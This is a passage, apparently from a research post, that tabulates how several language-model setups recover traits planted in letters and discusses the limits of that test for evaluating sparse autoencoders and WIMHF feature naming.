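| Language model compares letters in pairs, and a statistical model combines the results | 16 | 16 |
| One language model reads all the letters | 13 | 13 |
| Several language models each read some of the letters | 12 | 11 |

In the last row, four traits are missing and one is present under the wrong name. An audit of feature names could uncover the wrong name but not the missing traits. Arnaudo and colleagues didn't test an SAE, and they made their letters an easy case in one respect by keeping the traits nearly independent of each other and limiting their correlation with length. A test of WIMHF with planted traits should include some that overlap, as traits do in real responses.
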